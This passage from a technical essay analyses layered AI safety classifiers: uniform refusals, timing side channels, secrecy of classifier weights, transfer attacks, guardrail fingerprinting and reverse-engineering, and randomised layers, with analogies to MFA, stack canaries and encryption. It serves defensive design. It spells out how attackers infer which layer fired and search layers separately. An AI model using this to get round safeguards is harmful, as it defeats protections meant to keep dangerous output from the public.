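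Current systems do not yet do this. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three formats: a special status when a classifier intervenes, an error code when the input fails a validation check, and ordinary text when the model refuses. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) say the model's refusals share the classifiers' status, but developers can still see which classifier fired from a separate category field.

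The sample refusal in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* also contains a usage record with 412 input tokens and no output tokens, which shows that the request was blocked before the model gave any answer. The usage record and the bill therefore also have to be the same whichever layer fires. The operator could, for example, charge only for the input of every refused request and bear the cost of answers that the output classifier withholds.

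### Refusals written by the main model

McKenzie and colleagues suggest making the classifiers' refusals resemble the model's. When a classifier fires, the operator prompts the main model to write a refusal, so the wording varies as it does in the model's own refusals. The extra computation is generating one short refusal per block.

The model's own refusals often mention the subject of the request. To do the same after a classifier fires, the model has to read the request again, including any instructions an attacker put there, so the output classifier should check the refusal too. The model also has no information about why the classifier fired, so any reason it gives is a guess and may mislead an honest user. A model told to refuse may also write differently from one that refuses unprompted, so the operator should repeat the audit with the new refusals.

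This method also removes part of the timing signal. Suppose that the input classifier takes 0.2 seconds and the output classifier 0.5, and that the model needs 1.5 seconds to write a short refusal and 20 to write a full answer. The output classifier reads everything the model writes. An outsider would then see these delays, in seconds:

| Design | Input classifier blocks | Main model refuses | Output classifier blocks |
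|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first block, fixed message | 0.2 | 2.2 | 20.7 |
| Stop at the first block, main model writes the refusal | 2.2 | 2.2 | 22.7 |
| Run every stage, fixed message | 2.2 or 20.7 | 2.2 | 20.7 |
| Hold every refusal until 30 seconds | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the model writes a few sentences of refusal even when the input classifier blocks a request, the block takes as long as the model's own refusal, and the attacker can't tell the two apart by timing. The attacker can still recognize blocks by the output classifier. But if each layer lets through 1 attempt in 100, having to get past the first two layers jointly raises the expected search from 300 attempts to 10,100.

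### Running every stage after an early block

McKenzie and colleagues also recommend sending each request through all the stages, even if an early one flags it. The pipeline then discards the answer to a flagged request, so a block by the input classifier no longer arrives sooner than a block by a later stage.

In the third row of the table, the delay still depends on what the model did with the request. It is 2.2 seconds if the model refused and 20.7 seconds if it wrote an answer. An outsider can therefore tell whether the model would have complied even when the input classifier blocked the request, which a pipeline that stops at the first block does not reveal. The two classifiers are now hard to tell apart, but every attempt shows whether the model refused, and the expected search is again about 10,100 attempts.

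Running blocked requests through the whole pipeline adds little to the cost of ordinary traffic. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and its input classifier blocks 1 per cent of them. Writing an answer costs 1 cent, and each of the two classifier checks costs a tenth of a cent. If the pipeline stops when the input classifier blocks a request, the 990,000 requests that go on cost $11,880 and the 10,000 blocked ones cost $10, for a total of $11,890. If every request runs to the end, the total is $12,000, which is 0.9 per cent more.

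An attacker who sends a million extra requests that the input classifier blocks would cost the provider $1,000 if the pipeline stops early, or $12,000 if it does not, which would double the day's bill. A provider can pass some of this cost on by charging for refusals. In three categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It limits the charge to categories where it measures few false refusals, since honest users would otherwise pay for the classifier's mistakes.

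### Fixed response times and the loss of streaming

Sending every refusal after the same fixed delay hides the timing differences between layers without the extra computation of running the later stages. Random delays are weaker, because an attacker can average them out. The fixed delay has to be longer than nearly every answer takes to finish. If it were 30 seconds, a refusal after 40 seconds would point to the output classifier. Capping the length of answers would allow a shorter delay, but would be worse for users who want long answers. With a 30-second delay, a user whose harmless request is blocked by the input classifier also waits 30 seconds for a refusal that could have been sent after a fifth of a second.

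All these designs assume that nobody sees any of the answer until the output classifier has approved it. Many services stream the words as the model writes them, so an answer cut off halfway reveals that the output classifier stopped it. To hide this, the provider has to give up streaming for everyone. In the example, answers to the 990,000 harmless requests would each start appearing about 20 seconds later, which adds up to 5,500 hours of waiting a day. This delay matters far more than the $110 for extra computing.

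A provider can hold back only the requests that look risky. OpenAI does something similar for GPT-5.6 with some requests about cybersecurity or biology. The user sees a notice that an extra safety check is running, and then either the answer or the message "This content can't be shown". Some older notices named the suspected risk. The new wording discloses less, but the user can still tell from the notice and the delay that something flagged the request. The user learns less from them if the account has a lot of recent risky activity, because the check may then run on every request for a while, whatever its subject.

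### Passing flagged requests to a weaker model

Some providers send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with strong hacking skills, it routed high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Anthropic lets developers have declined requests retried on another Claude model.

If a provider switched models silently, it would hide more than any standard message could, because the attacker would not know for certain that a layer had fired. But OpenAI shows which model responded in the request logs, and Anthropic names the model that answered and lists every attempt. Only a classifier's block triggers Anthropic's retry, so an attacker who sees the switch can tell that a classifier blocked the request rather than the model refusing it. Anthropic has also made the switch easier to see.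 In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues described retries that left no mark in a streamed answer if the block came before the first word, but according to later documentation, a marker appears in that case.

If the switch isn't disclosed, a customer who has paid for the stronger model could mistake a weaker answer for its best work, and a developer's quality tests would mix results from two models. Rerouting also delays the start of the answer, because the first attempt has to fail before the second begins. Moving a long conversation to a new model normally costs 1.25 to 2 times the usual input price, although Anthropic charged only 10 per cent of that price for retries from Claude Fable 5. The provider also has to be confident that the weaker model can't do serious harm with requests that the stronger one isn't allowed to answer.

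### What the choice of request reveals

Even uniform refusals hide which layer fired only when several layers could have blocked the request. If only one would have blocked it, the refusal identifies that layer, regardless of its wording or timing.

Suppose one layer blocks half of all requests of a certain kind, while the other two layers each block 2 per cent of them. The chance that at least one layer blocks such a request is 1 − 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 52 per cent. Given a refusal, the chance that the strict layer blocked the request is 0.5/0.52, or about 96 per cent. An attacker working on one layer with requests that the others nearly always pass needs only about 4 per cent more attempts than one who can see that layer's decisions directly.

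Such requests serve the same purpose as the tenant's key in Blaze's master-keyed lock, but an attacker may not have any. Finding text that reliably passes the other layers can take most of the attacker's effort, and the text may stop passing once the attacker changes it. Uniform refusals make such text harder to find, but they can't make a guesser less accurate at identifying which layer fired than it could be from the requests alone.

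Designers want layers that fail on different inputs, so that a single attempt rarely passes them all. But if the layers differ because they block different subjects, many requests will be blocked by only one of them. It is better for all the layers to enforce the same policy by different methods. The operator can check this by sending a sample of refused requests through every layer and counting how many only one layer would have blocked.

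### The precedent of multi-factor login

The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for organisations that handle payment cards, faced the same choice with logins. Multi-factor login requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a device that produces one-time codes; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint.

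In *Multi-Factor Authentication* (2017), the PCI Security Standards Council advised that a login should not show whether any factor was right until the user has submitted all of them. Otherwise, it reasoned, an intruder who can work out whether each factor is valid faces only a series of single-factor steps. The intruder can then search for each factor separately instead of having to search for all of them jointly. The Council's example was a system that accepts a password and then asks for a fingerprint, which it classed as "multi-step". In *Is "two-step" authentication the same as "two-factor" or "multi-factor" authentication?* (2017), published the same month, the Council said that they are not the same.

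The advice was supplementary and not part of the Council's binding standard. In an interview for Gray (2017), *Understanding New PCI Guidance on MFA*, one of the Council's directors said that it might become a requirement later. By 2024, the Council's position was more relaxed. PCI Security Standards Council's *For PCI DSS, can multi-factor authentication (MFA) implementations indicate the success of* (2024) confirms that a login may show that one factor was right before asking for the next, as long as nobody gets in without passing them all. It recommends one of two stricter designs. The login can withhold feedback until it has every factor, or it can first check a factor that is unique to the session, such as a one-time code, and only then one that stays the same, such as a password.

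The answer doesn't explain the second option, but the cost formulas suggest why it works. Suppose an intruder has to guess a password from 10,000 likely ones and a code from 1,000,000 possible ones, with one guess at each per session. If the login checks the password first and shows the result, the intruder can find the password in about 5,000 sessions on average, keep it, and then needs another 1,000,000 for the code. If the login checks the code first, a correct guess is useless in the next session, so the intruder has to guess the code again for every password. The average is then about 5,000 × 1,000,000, or five billion sessions. It is this high even though the login shows whether the code was right, because retention for the code is no better than chance.

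Real login systems cut off guessing long before this. A more practical danger of checking the password first is that a thief with a list of stolen passwords can learn which ones still work, then try them elsewhere or trick their owners into giving up a code.

The Council does not say why it never made the 2017 advice binding. A plausible reason is that many systems already asked for a password first, and replacing them would have cost more than the added protection seemed worth. If so, that is discouraging for AI pipelines, where uniform refusals require more computation. A login can collect both factors on one form before checking either, but a pipeline must generate a whole answer before its last layer can judge it.

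### People who need to know why

When a classifier blocks a harmless question, the person who asked it often doesn't know what to correct, unlike an honest user who mistypes a password. Most people who receive refusals may be in this position. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the pipeline blocks every harmful request and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it refuses 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so 99 per cent of refusals are mistakes. These rates are invented, but Bricken and colleagues describe the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 as deliberately conservative and acknowledge that legitimate technical work sometimes triggers them.

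Developers need a more specific reason for a refusal, because their software has to handle different refusals differently. Anthropic warns that resending a request to the same model usually brings another refusal. Another model can often answer it, but when the request asks the model to reproduce its private reasoning, Anthropic recommends no substitute and tells developers to change the prompt. With one generic code, the software couldn't select the right response. Similarly, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives a distinct error code for cybersecurity blocks, so developers can tell them from technical faults.

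Much of this conflict disappears if the provider tells users which rule the request broke but not which layer flagged it. Every layer, including the main model, would use the same short list of policy areas, so that a refusal labeled "biology" could come from any of them. This works only if more than one layer covers each area, because if a single classifier handles biology, the label reveals the layer. The provider would also have to sort the main model's refusals into these areas, and would get some wrong.

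A service can also correct wrongful blocks without publicly revealing which layer fired. OpenAI asks users who report one to include the exact message, the time and the request ID if they have it. Staff can use the ID to look up the layer in the logs, while outsiders learn nothing from it. Users still have to wait for an answer, and those who don't know why they were refused may never report the block.

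### When the law requires a reason

Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act. The article requires hosting providers to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict a user's information on the grounds that it is illegal or breaks their terms. Restrictions include removing, blocking or demoting the information, suspending the service, and closing the user's account.

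Whether this applies to a chatbot is unsettled. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act, the first AI chatbot it had classified this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the duties of very large search engines (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*). But the Act is unclear on whether a search engine is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that search engines are hosting services because, to provide their service, they store what users type, and that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores prompts and the custom versions users build. They acknowledge that scholars have not reached a consensus.

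Even if Article 17 applies, it isn't obvious that declining to answer a question restricts information the user provided, though closing the user's account is a much clearer case of restriction. In either case, the duty concerns the grounds for the decision. The provider must also disclose any use of automated means, but it can do that without naming the classifier. Refusing without giving a reason is legally riskier for the provider than citing the rule without revealing which layer fired.

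### Detailed reasons for verified customers

A provider could reserve fuller explanations of refusals for customers whose identity it has checked. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme already reviews security professionals and organisations before giving them fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. These customers are the most likely to be refused wrongly, and they have more to lose from misusing an explanation than someone with an anonymous account.

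However, one dishonest or hacked account would be enough to undo the benefit. With three layers that each let through 1 attempt in 100, whoever controls that account could work out how to get past each layer separately, in about 300 attempts altogether. They could then pass the result to people who see only uniform refusals and would otherwise need a million attempts. A verified company might also forward the detailed codes to its own customers without thinking. OpenAI already forbids organisations from extending Trusted Access to customers or third parties. A provider would need a similar rule for explanations, and would need to closely monitor the accounts that receive them.

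Verification also excludes students and small developers who have no organisation to vouch for them, so the provider should give everyone the policy area and request number. Few verified customers also need to know which layer refused the request, because a security team can usually adjust its work once it knows which rule was applied. Contracted testers do need to know the layer, since their job is to find weaknesses in particular layers, and the provider can tell them on separate accounts with their own limits.

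## Keeping the identity of the layers secret

Uniform refusals and query budgets hinder an attacker's search only while it must run on the real pipeline. If attackers know that the input classifier is a model anyone can download, they can search on a private copy instead and see its verdict, and often its score, on every attempt. McKenzie and colleagues expect such transfer attacks to be harder to catch through monitoring than attacks developed on the pipeline itself.

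An attacker's copy of the layers need not be exact. McKenzie and colleagues developed their transfer attack on classifiers built from Alibaba's Qwen3, and it succeeded on 33 per cent of questions against a target whose classifiers were built from Google's Gemma 2. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) reports that using open models to refine attacks made them more effective against Azure Prompt Shield, a commercial filter from Microsoft, though it tested no other closed service. Secrecy therefore helps only if it forces the attacker to use a substitute so different from the real layers that few successful attacks transfer.

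If one text in 200 carries over from the substitute to the real pipeline, instead of the one in 20 assumed earlier, the average search rises from 6,000 to 60,000 attempts on the substitute and from 20 to 200 on the real pipeline. The extra attempts on the substitute may take only computing time. But a provider that blocks accounts after ten refusals would stop about 95 per cent of attackers who have one account each, up from 60 per cent.

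Hiding which of several public classifiers a pipeline uses achieves much less. Suppose an attacker knows that the input and output classifiers both come from a list of ten, and that each classifier on the list takes 100 attempts to solve in either position. Solving them all takes 2 × 10 × 100 = 2,000 attempts on copies. If the solutions are reliable and don't interfere, the attacker has at most 10 × 10 = 100 pairs to try on the real pipeline, or about 20 trials if refusals show which classifier blocked the request. Uniform refusals still help, but someone with a few accounts can easily send 100 requests.

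### What withholding the classifiers costs

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers keep production classifiers and closely related models out of public releases and moderation services. They also suggest training classifiers on private data or building them on a base model that isn't public. They did not measure how much any of these steps would reduce transfer.

A public release is the hardest exposure to undo, because people keep the copies they have downloaded, but outside researchers depend on such releases. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which studies how to estimate whether a safeguard's decision is correct, uses three open models from IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI as stand-ins for closed ones. Small developers would lose even more without open releases, since many can't train a classifier of their own. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites 335,571 downloads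 of the open classifier LlamaGuard3 in March 2025 and 1,021,359 of another, AegisPermissive.

A company can serve both groups by releasing a classifier that it trained separately from the one it uses, but it then has to maintain two. McKenzie and colleagues released their own pipeline for other researchers to study, without revealing anything about any company's private classifiers.

A moderation service, which customers might use to screen comments on a website, exposes a classifier less than a download does. An attacker doesn't get the model's weights, and the company can log and limit the attacker's attempts. Closing the service would deprive customers who may never use the chatbot. The company could instead run the service on an unrelated model, but customers would then no longer get the classifier that the company trusts with its own product.

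Keeping a classifier's training data private makes it harder to build a close substitute. It also prevents outsiders from tracing the classifier's mistakes to their source. For example, outside researchers who notice that the classifier blocks harmless medical questions in one dialect can't check whether the training examples in that dialect contained errors or were missing.

If a classifier is built on a non-public base model, the attacker can't start from the same weights. Few developers outside the companies that train large models have access to such a model, so this option rarely helps small firms that build on open models. Outside researchers also can't reproduce published results about the classifier.

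### Kerckhoffs's objection

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher system. The second was that the system should not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. He meant the tables, code books and machines, not the key, which correspondents should be able to change at will under the third requirement. If many people carry a secret code book, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle, even if every clerk is loyal. A classifier has a similar problem, because engineers, hosting companies and testers may all handle it.

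Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it creates false confidence and keeps out people who would have found the flaws. An assessor can apply their distinction by calculating what a search would cost an attacker who had a copy of every layer. If that cost is high enough, secrecy is extra protection. Otherwise, the provider is depending on nobody ever getting a copy.

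Computer scientists who study attacks on classifiers have adopted the same principle. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends assuming that an attacker knows at least the model's architecture and training algorithm, and can query it. The defender can still keep some things secret, such as the weights and the training data. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such a secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. A secret that meets both conditions works like a key, so keeping it is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

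A provider that uses a public classifier can easily switch to another and set a new threshold. But the classifier's name makes a poor secret key, because an attacker can try every plausible one. If the classifier is a general model following written instructions, the provider can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. The transfer attack worked without the real instructions, though, so keeping them secret may not help much.

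Weights are more like a key, but replacing them means retraining the classifier and checking again how many harmless requests it blocks. That probably takes days or weeks, whereas the transfer attack took 15 processor-hours to develop. A classifier retrained on the same data may also have the same weaknesses. The provider can test this by collecting texts that get past the old classifier and counting how many also get past the new one.

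New training data would probably change the weaknesses more, but somebody has to write or collect it. Replacing a non-public base model could mean training another large model. So the secrets that should do most to prevent transfer are also the hardest for a provider to replace.

Some researchers have tried to give image classifiers a small, separate key. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key determines how the system alters each image before classifying it, but changing the key requires retraining the model. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes networks with built-in keys, designed so that an attack on one network fails on another with a different key. An attacker who can query one of these networks can still develop an attack on it.

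Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential, but warned against counting on it during a long campaign. A thief who copies a classifier also leaves the original in place, so the provider won't know that the secret needs replacing unless someone notices the theft.

### Identifying or imitating a hidden classifier

Yang and colleagues tested whether an outsider who can only send ordinary requests to a system could identify its classifier. Their method checks for one candidate at a time and needs only to know whether the system refused each request, so identical refusal messages don't prevent it. They used four open classifiers as candidates. For each of two main models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, they tested one system with no classifier and ten with different classifiers. The method was right every time, whether the classifier checked requests or answers. It was also right on 36 systems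 with different combinations of input and output classifiers.

Fine-tuning a classifier did not hide its origin. Two classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned from LlamaGuard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the test for LlamaGuard, where any score above 0.5 counts as a match. A provider that adapts a public classifier should therefore assume that outsiders may recognise the original.

Perfect results on ten classifiers are only weak evidence that the method would work among hundreds. Even among the ten, LlamaGuard3 came close to being misidentified when it scored 0.44 on a test for its predecessor, LlamaGuard2. Yang and colleagues also did not try to identify fully proprietary classifiers, which they call a harder problem.

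The method sends 50 requests for each candidate, and the system refuses most of them if the candidate is present. A limit on refusals would interrupt the test, though perhaps only after the attacker had seen enough to make a confident guess. Operators can run the same test on their own pipelines before relying on secrecy. Yang and colleagues point out that the test could also help a classifier's owner detect unauthorised use.

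Results are more mixed for identifying language models than for identifying classifiers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) concludes that reliably inferring a model's origin from its outputs alone remains difficult. In *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025), an automated method identified each of nine models correctly 18 to 20 times, but made 5 to 15 errors per model once a filter had reworded the answers to disguise them. Rewording can't protect a classifier, because attackers identify it by its decisions. To disguise the classifier, a provider would have to change some of those decisions, which would block more harmless requests or let more harmful ones through.

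An outsider who can't obtain a proprietary classifier may try to imitate it. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained an open model to imitate the filtering of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using only the services' responses and less than $85 of requests. They report that the copies matched the services' rules more than 92 per cent of the time, and distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 84 to 90 per cent accuracy.

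The first figure comes from multiple-choice questions about values, and the second compares the copies' decisions with the correct ones, so neither measures how often a copy and the original made the same decision on a request. The copies were also noticeably more permissive than the originals. On one measure of harmful output, where lower is safer, ChatGPT scored 0.025 and its copy scored 0.201.

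Each copy imitates a whole service, including the main model's own refusals, so it doesn't give an attacker separate layers to work on. Yao and colleagues also didn't test whether attacks developed on a copy would succeed against the real service; their transfer tests applied a copy trained on one set of requests to another set. To build a copy, an attacker must first send many requests to the real service, and Yao and colleagues suggest that providers watch for patterns typical of such probing. The published evidence therefore shows that outsiders can learn something about a private classifier's behaviour, which already fails the strict condition set by Carlini and colleagues. It doesn't show that outsiders can learn enough to search each layer separately.

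### What to publish and what to show only to auditors

Regulators, customers and people whose harmless requests are blocked all have reason to want the classifiers open to inspection. Hall and colleagues argue that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and that publishing flaws helps other designers avoid them. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the errors promptly.

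The need for quick fixes weakens the case for publishing a classifier's weights. A programmer can often close a software flaw completely with one correction. A classifier may let through many texts it should block, and training it to block the ones researchers report may leave others that an attacker can find using the published copy. Publication could therefore help attackers for longer than it does with ordinary software.

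A provider can tell the public most of what it needs to know without releasing the weights, which would give attackers a copy of the layers. It can publish the rules the layers enforce, how often they block harmless requests in each language, and when someone last tested the whole pipeline. The rate at which the layers miss harmful requests in each language is more sensitive, because an attacker could use it to choose a language. The provider could publish the overall rate and give the breakdown to auditors.

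Auditors could also run each layer separately, much as UK AISI did when it tested OpenAI's safeguards. They could check claims that outsiders can't, such as whether a production classifier is unrelated to any public model. Giving auditors the weights means more people could lose them, which was Kerckhoffs's worry about code books. The provider can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own computers and logging the auditors' requests. The auditors then need some assurance that they are testing the same classifier that customers face. They could, for example, compare its decisions with those of the live service on the same requests.

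A provider that chooses its own auditors may choose lenient ones. Researchers without a contract would have no access, though they can still report what they find from outside. Hall and colleagues describe the usual practice in computer security, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay that allows time for a fix. McKenzie and colleagues planned a similar delay for their findings on commercial systems.

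Providers could also publish classifiers after retiring them. Researchers could then study a real production classifier instead of a stand-in, and the public could check past claims about it. But if the replacement is similar, publishing the old classifier could help attackers get past the new one, so the provider should first test whether texts that pass the old classifier also pass the new one.

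## Making a solution to one layer useless by itself

A separate search also needs its solved parts to keep working. An attacker may see which layer fired, or even own a copy of every layer, and still gain little if each solution fails before the next one is ready. Designers can try to cause these failures by changing the layers during the search or by making them depend on each other. Both methods aim to lower retention. Lower retention raises every term after the first in the formula for a separate search.

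### A secret that changes after every wrong guess

Many programs keep a secret number, called a canary, in front of data that an attacker would like to overwrite. An attacker who feeds the program too much data overwrites the canary before reaching the target. The program shuts down if the canary no longer matches a protected copy. To avoid the shutdown, the attacker has to write the correct canary back.

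Servers often handle visitors by making copies of themselves, and every copy inherits the same canary. A wrong guess crashes one copy, but the attacker can continue on the next. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll, in *Preventing brute force attacks against stack canary protection on networking servers*, calculated how many guesses an attacker needs on a 32-bit system, where the canary has three random bytes and therefore 2²⁴ possible values. An attacker who can test one byte at a time needs at most 3 × 256 = 768 guesses, or 384 on average.

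Their repair gives each new copy a fresh random canary. A correctly guessed first byte is then useless after the next crash, and the average number of guesses rises from 384 to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. For an attacker who can only guess whole canaries, the same repair only doubles the average, because the attacker loses only the ability to rule out failed guesses. Marco-Gisbert and Ripoll think this small gain is one reason others had not taken the idea seriously.

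Changing one secret can also protect another that stays the same. Many servers load their code at a random place in memory, which the attacker also has to guess. In the example, there are 256 possible places, and all copies use the same one. If the canary is fixed, the attacker can find it first and then find the place, in 2²³ + 2⁷ guesses on average. If the canary changes, a wrong guess at the place crashes the copy, which also replaces the canary. The attacker then has to guess both correctly at once, which takes 2²⁴ × 2⁸ = 2³² attempts on average, about 512 times as many. A login that checks a one-time code before the password has the same effect.

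Setting a new canary takes about two microseconds. However, a copied process also inherits its parent's unfinished function calls, which are stored with the old canary. Petsios, Kemerlis and colleagues (2015) point out in *DynaGuard* that when the copy returns to one of these calls, the canaries won't match and the copy will shut down, even without an attack. Their version keeps a list of the stored canaries and updates them all, which slows programs by 1.2 per cent on average.

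### Classifiers that change

A new random number is unrelated to the old one, but a retrained classifier may keep the old one's weaknesses, so some of the texts an attacker found to get past the old classifier may also get past the new one.

The timing matters as well. Suppose, generously to the defender, that nothing carries over, and that the provider replaces three layers with bypass probabilities of 1/100 after a fixed number of attempts:

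| Provider replaces all three layers after | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts | 300 |
| 100 attempts | 1,230 |
| 30 attempts | 9,000 |
| 10 attempts | 88,000 |
| every attempt | 1,000,000 |

Replacing the layers every 1,000 attempts achieves almost nothing, because nearly every search has finished by then. To restore most of the joint search, the provider has to replace them well before an attacker would normally solve even one. Retraining is too slow for that. If the provider replaces the layers weekly, an attacker who sends requests quickly can still finish in time.

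A faster method is to train several classifiers in advance and choose one at random for each request, but then old versions are reused. Suppose the input classifier comes from a pool of ten whose weaknesses are unrelated. A text that passes one of them will pass a random draw about 11 per cent of the time, including the times it passes one of the other nine by luck. With three layers that each let through 1 in 100 attempts, the average search rises from 300 attempts to about 1,900, still far below a million.

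Random choice also lets an attacker gain by resending the same text, whereas a fixed classifier gives the same verdict every time. If a classifier blocks a text 90 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 22 identical attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 per cent. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested it on an image classifier that randomly changes several copies of each picture and takes the majority verdict. When an attacker could resubmit pictures, a version that made the same changes every time was more robust than the random one.

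A more careful attacker looks for an input that works whatever the random draw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did this against image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by optimising against the average of many draws. One defence randomly transformed each picture before classifying it, and their attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues later warned that even an exponentially large set of random variants may not make attacks exponentially harder, since an input that defeats a moderate number of draws often defeats the rest.

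A short calculation shows why the size of the set matters so little. If a text passes 20 random draws in a row, one can be 95 per cent confident that it passes at least 86 per cent of all draws, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The result is the same for 50 variants as for 50 trillion. (An attacker who picked the text from many candidates needs a longer run, since some candidates will pass 20 times by luck.)

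Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that, in their model, for any fixed classifier there is a randomised one that performs better. Their design kept 55 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small pictures under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42 per cent for a leading alternative. This is compatible with the Nag Factor, because accuracy is measured on one verdict per picture, whereas an attacker who can resubmit needs only one mistake. Random choice therefore makes most sense where attackers get few attempts.

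A little variation may be enough to get the benefit. Lucas and colleagues attacked another image defence, which adds random noise to a picture and then cleans it. It classified 88 per cent of attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise each time, 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern, and 83 per cent when it alternated between two. Using three patterns worked as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning, but varying the noise added the other 21 points.

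Evidence on language models is thinner. According to the survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a method proposed in 2023 that chooses at random among several models reduced attack success from 37.5 per cent to zero. That result may be weak evidence of how the method would perform against attackers who adapt, because the pipeline that McKenzie and colleagues defeated with a staged attack had also held the success rate of every conventional attack to zero.

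The closest thing to a test of changing layers comes from malware detection. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) attacked several detectors designed to keep changing. Some hardly changed. One could replace its models only after standing idle for a while, and another was supposed to choose among several models but always used the same one. A third replaced its models after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such estimated that number by submitting one program thousands of times and noting when the verdict changed, so an attacker could plan to finish before the next replacement.

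The detectors that changed more and used more varied kinds of model resisted attacks better, although some attacks still defeated them often. Even the most changeable one gave different verdicts on the same program only 5.7 per cent of the time on Android and 2.7 per cent on Windows. These rates come from an ordinary test set and may be higher for programs near the borderline, but most of what an attacker learns from such a detector probably stays true. Rashid and Such recommend mixing different families of model, changing them on a schedule that users can't trigger, and assuming that the schedule will leak.

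They also want detectors to notice and respond to an attack in progress. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) proposes something similar for language models. The safeguard starts with an empty memory and turns the jailbreak attempts it observes (requests built to get past safeguards) into new rules, without changing the model. Such a rule could block the specific part of an attack that the attacker has just worked out, which general retraining may miss. But the safeguard has to recognise the attempt first, and the parts most valuable to an attacker are the ones that looked harmless. The rules may also block harmless requests that resemble an old attack, so someone has to review them as they accumulate.

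Varying classifiers between accounts may be more useful for stopping attackers from sharing solutions. If a provider permanently assigns each account one of ten classifiers, resubmitting a blocked text from the same account doesn't help. An attacker who finds a way past their account's classifier can still use it, but if the classifiers' weaknesses are unrelated, the same method will work on only about one in ten of other people's accounts. This does little against one person with many accounts.

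### Encryption that nobody can test in parts

Cryptographers have made partial solutions useless without changing any secret. With most ways of encrypting a long message, an attacker can test a guessed key by decrypting just one block. Ronald Rivest's *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform* (1997) calls such methods separable. It proposes strongly non-separable encryption, in which nobody can feasibly learn anything about any one block of the message without decrypting all the blocks.

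His package transform prepares a message of s blocks, m₁ to mₛ, before the usual encryption. The sender chooses a random key K′ and uses it to mask every block, then adds a final block in which K′ itself is hidden:

masked block i = mᵢ ⊕ E(K′, i)

final block = K′ ⊕ h₁ ⊕ h₂ ⊕ … ⊕ hₛ

Here E is a cipher, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, which is undone by applying it again with the same block, and each h is a scrambled value that anyone can calculate from one masked block. The sender then encrypts all these blocks with the ordinary secret key. A receiver with the key decrypts the blocks, calculates the h values, XORs them with the final block to get K′, and uses K′ to unmask the message. If any block is missing, K′ and every part of the message stay unknown.

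The sender and receiver do about three times as much work as usual. Someone trying every key has to decrypt the whole message for each guess, which multiplies the search time by the number of blocks. In Rivest's example, an eight-megabyte message has about a million blocks, so a 40-bit key is as hard to find as a 60-bit one. Rivest argued this informally, and Desai later treated it formally in *The Security of All-or-Nothing Encryption*.

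In that example, the transform increases the work per key but not the number of keys to try. It can also increase the number of guesses if different parts of the message have different keys. Suppose each half has its own 40-bit key. With ordinary encryption, the attacker can search for the keys one after the other, in at most 2⁴⁰ + 2⁴⁰ = 2⁴¹ guesses. If the transform covers the whole message, the attacker can't confirm either key until both are right, so the search takes up to 2⁴⁰ × 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ guesses.

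Rivest also suggests adding a check block, calculated from the whole message and a shared secret, so the receiver can detect tampering. Authenticated encryption includes such a check as standard. With the encrypt-first order that Boldyreva and colleagues analysed, an attacker who alters one part learns only that the whole message failed the check.

These designs have drawbacks that a pipeline would share. The receiver needs the complete message before reading any of it, just as a pipeline that approves only complete answers can't stream them. One damaged block is also likely to spoil the entire message. A bigger obstacle for AI is that classifiers lack the exactness of cryptographic checks. An attacker can often change a few words of a text that passed a classifier without changing the verdict, so dependence between classifiers can lower retention but can't bring it down to chance by design.

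### One classifier for the request and the answer

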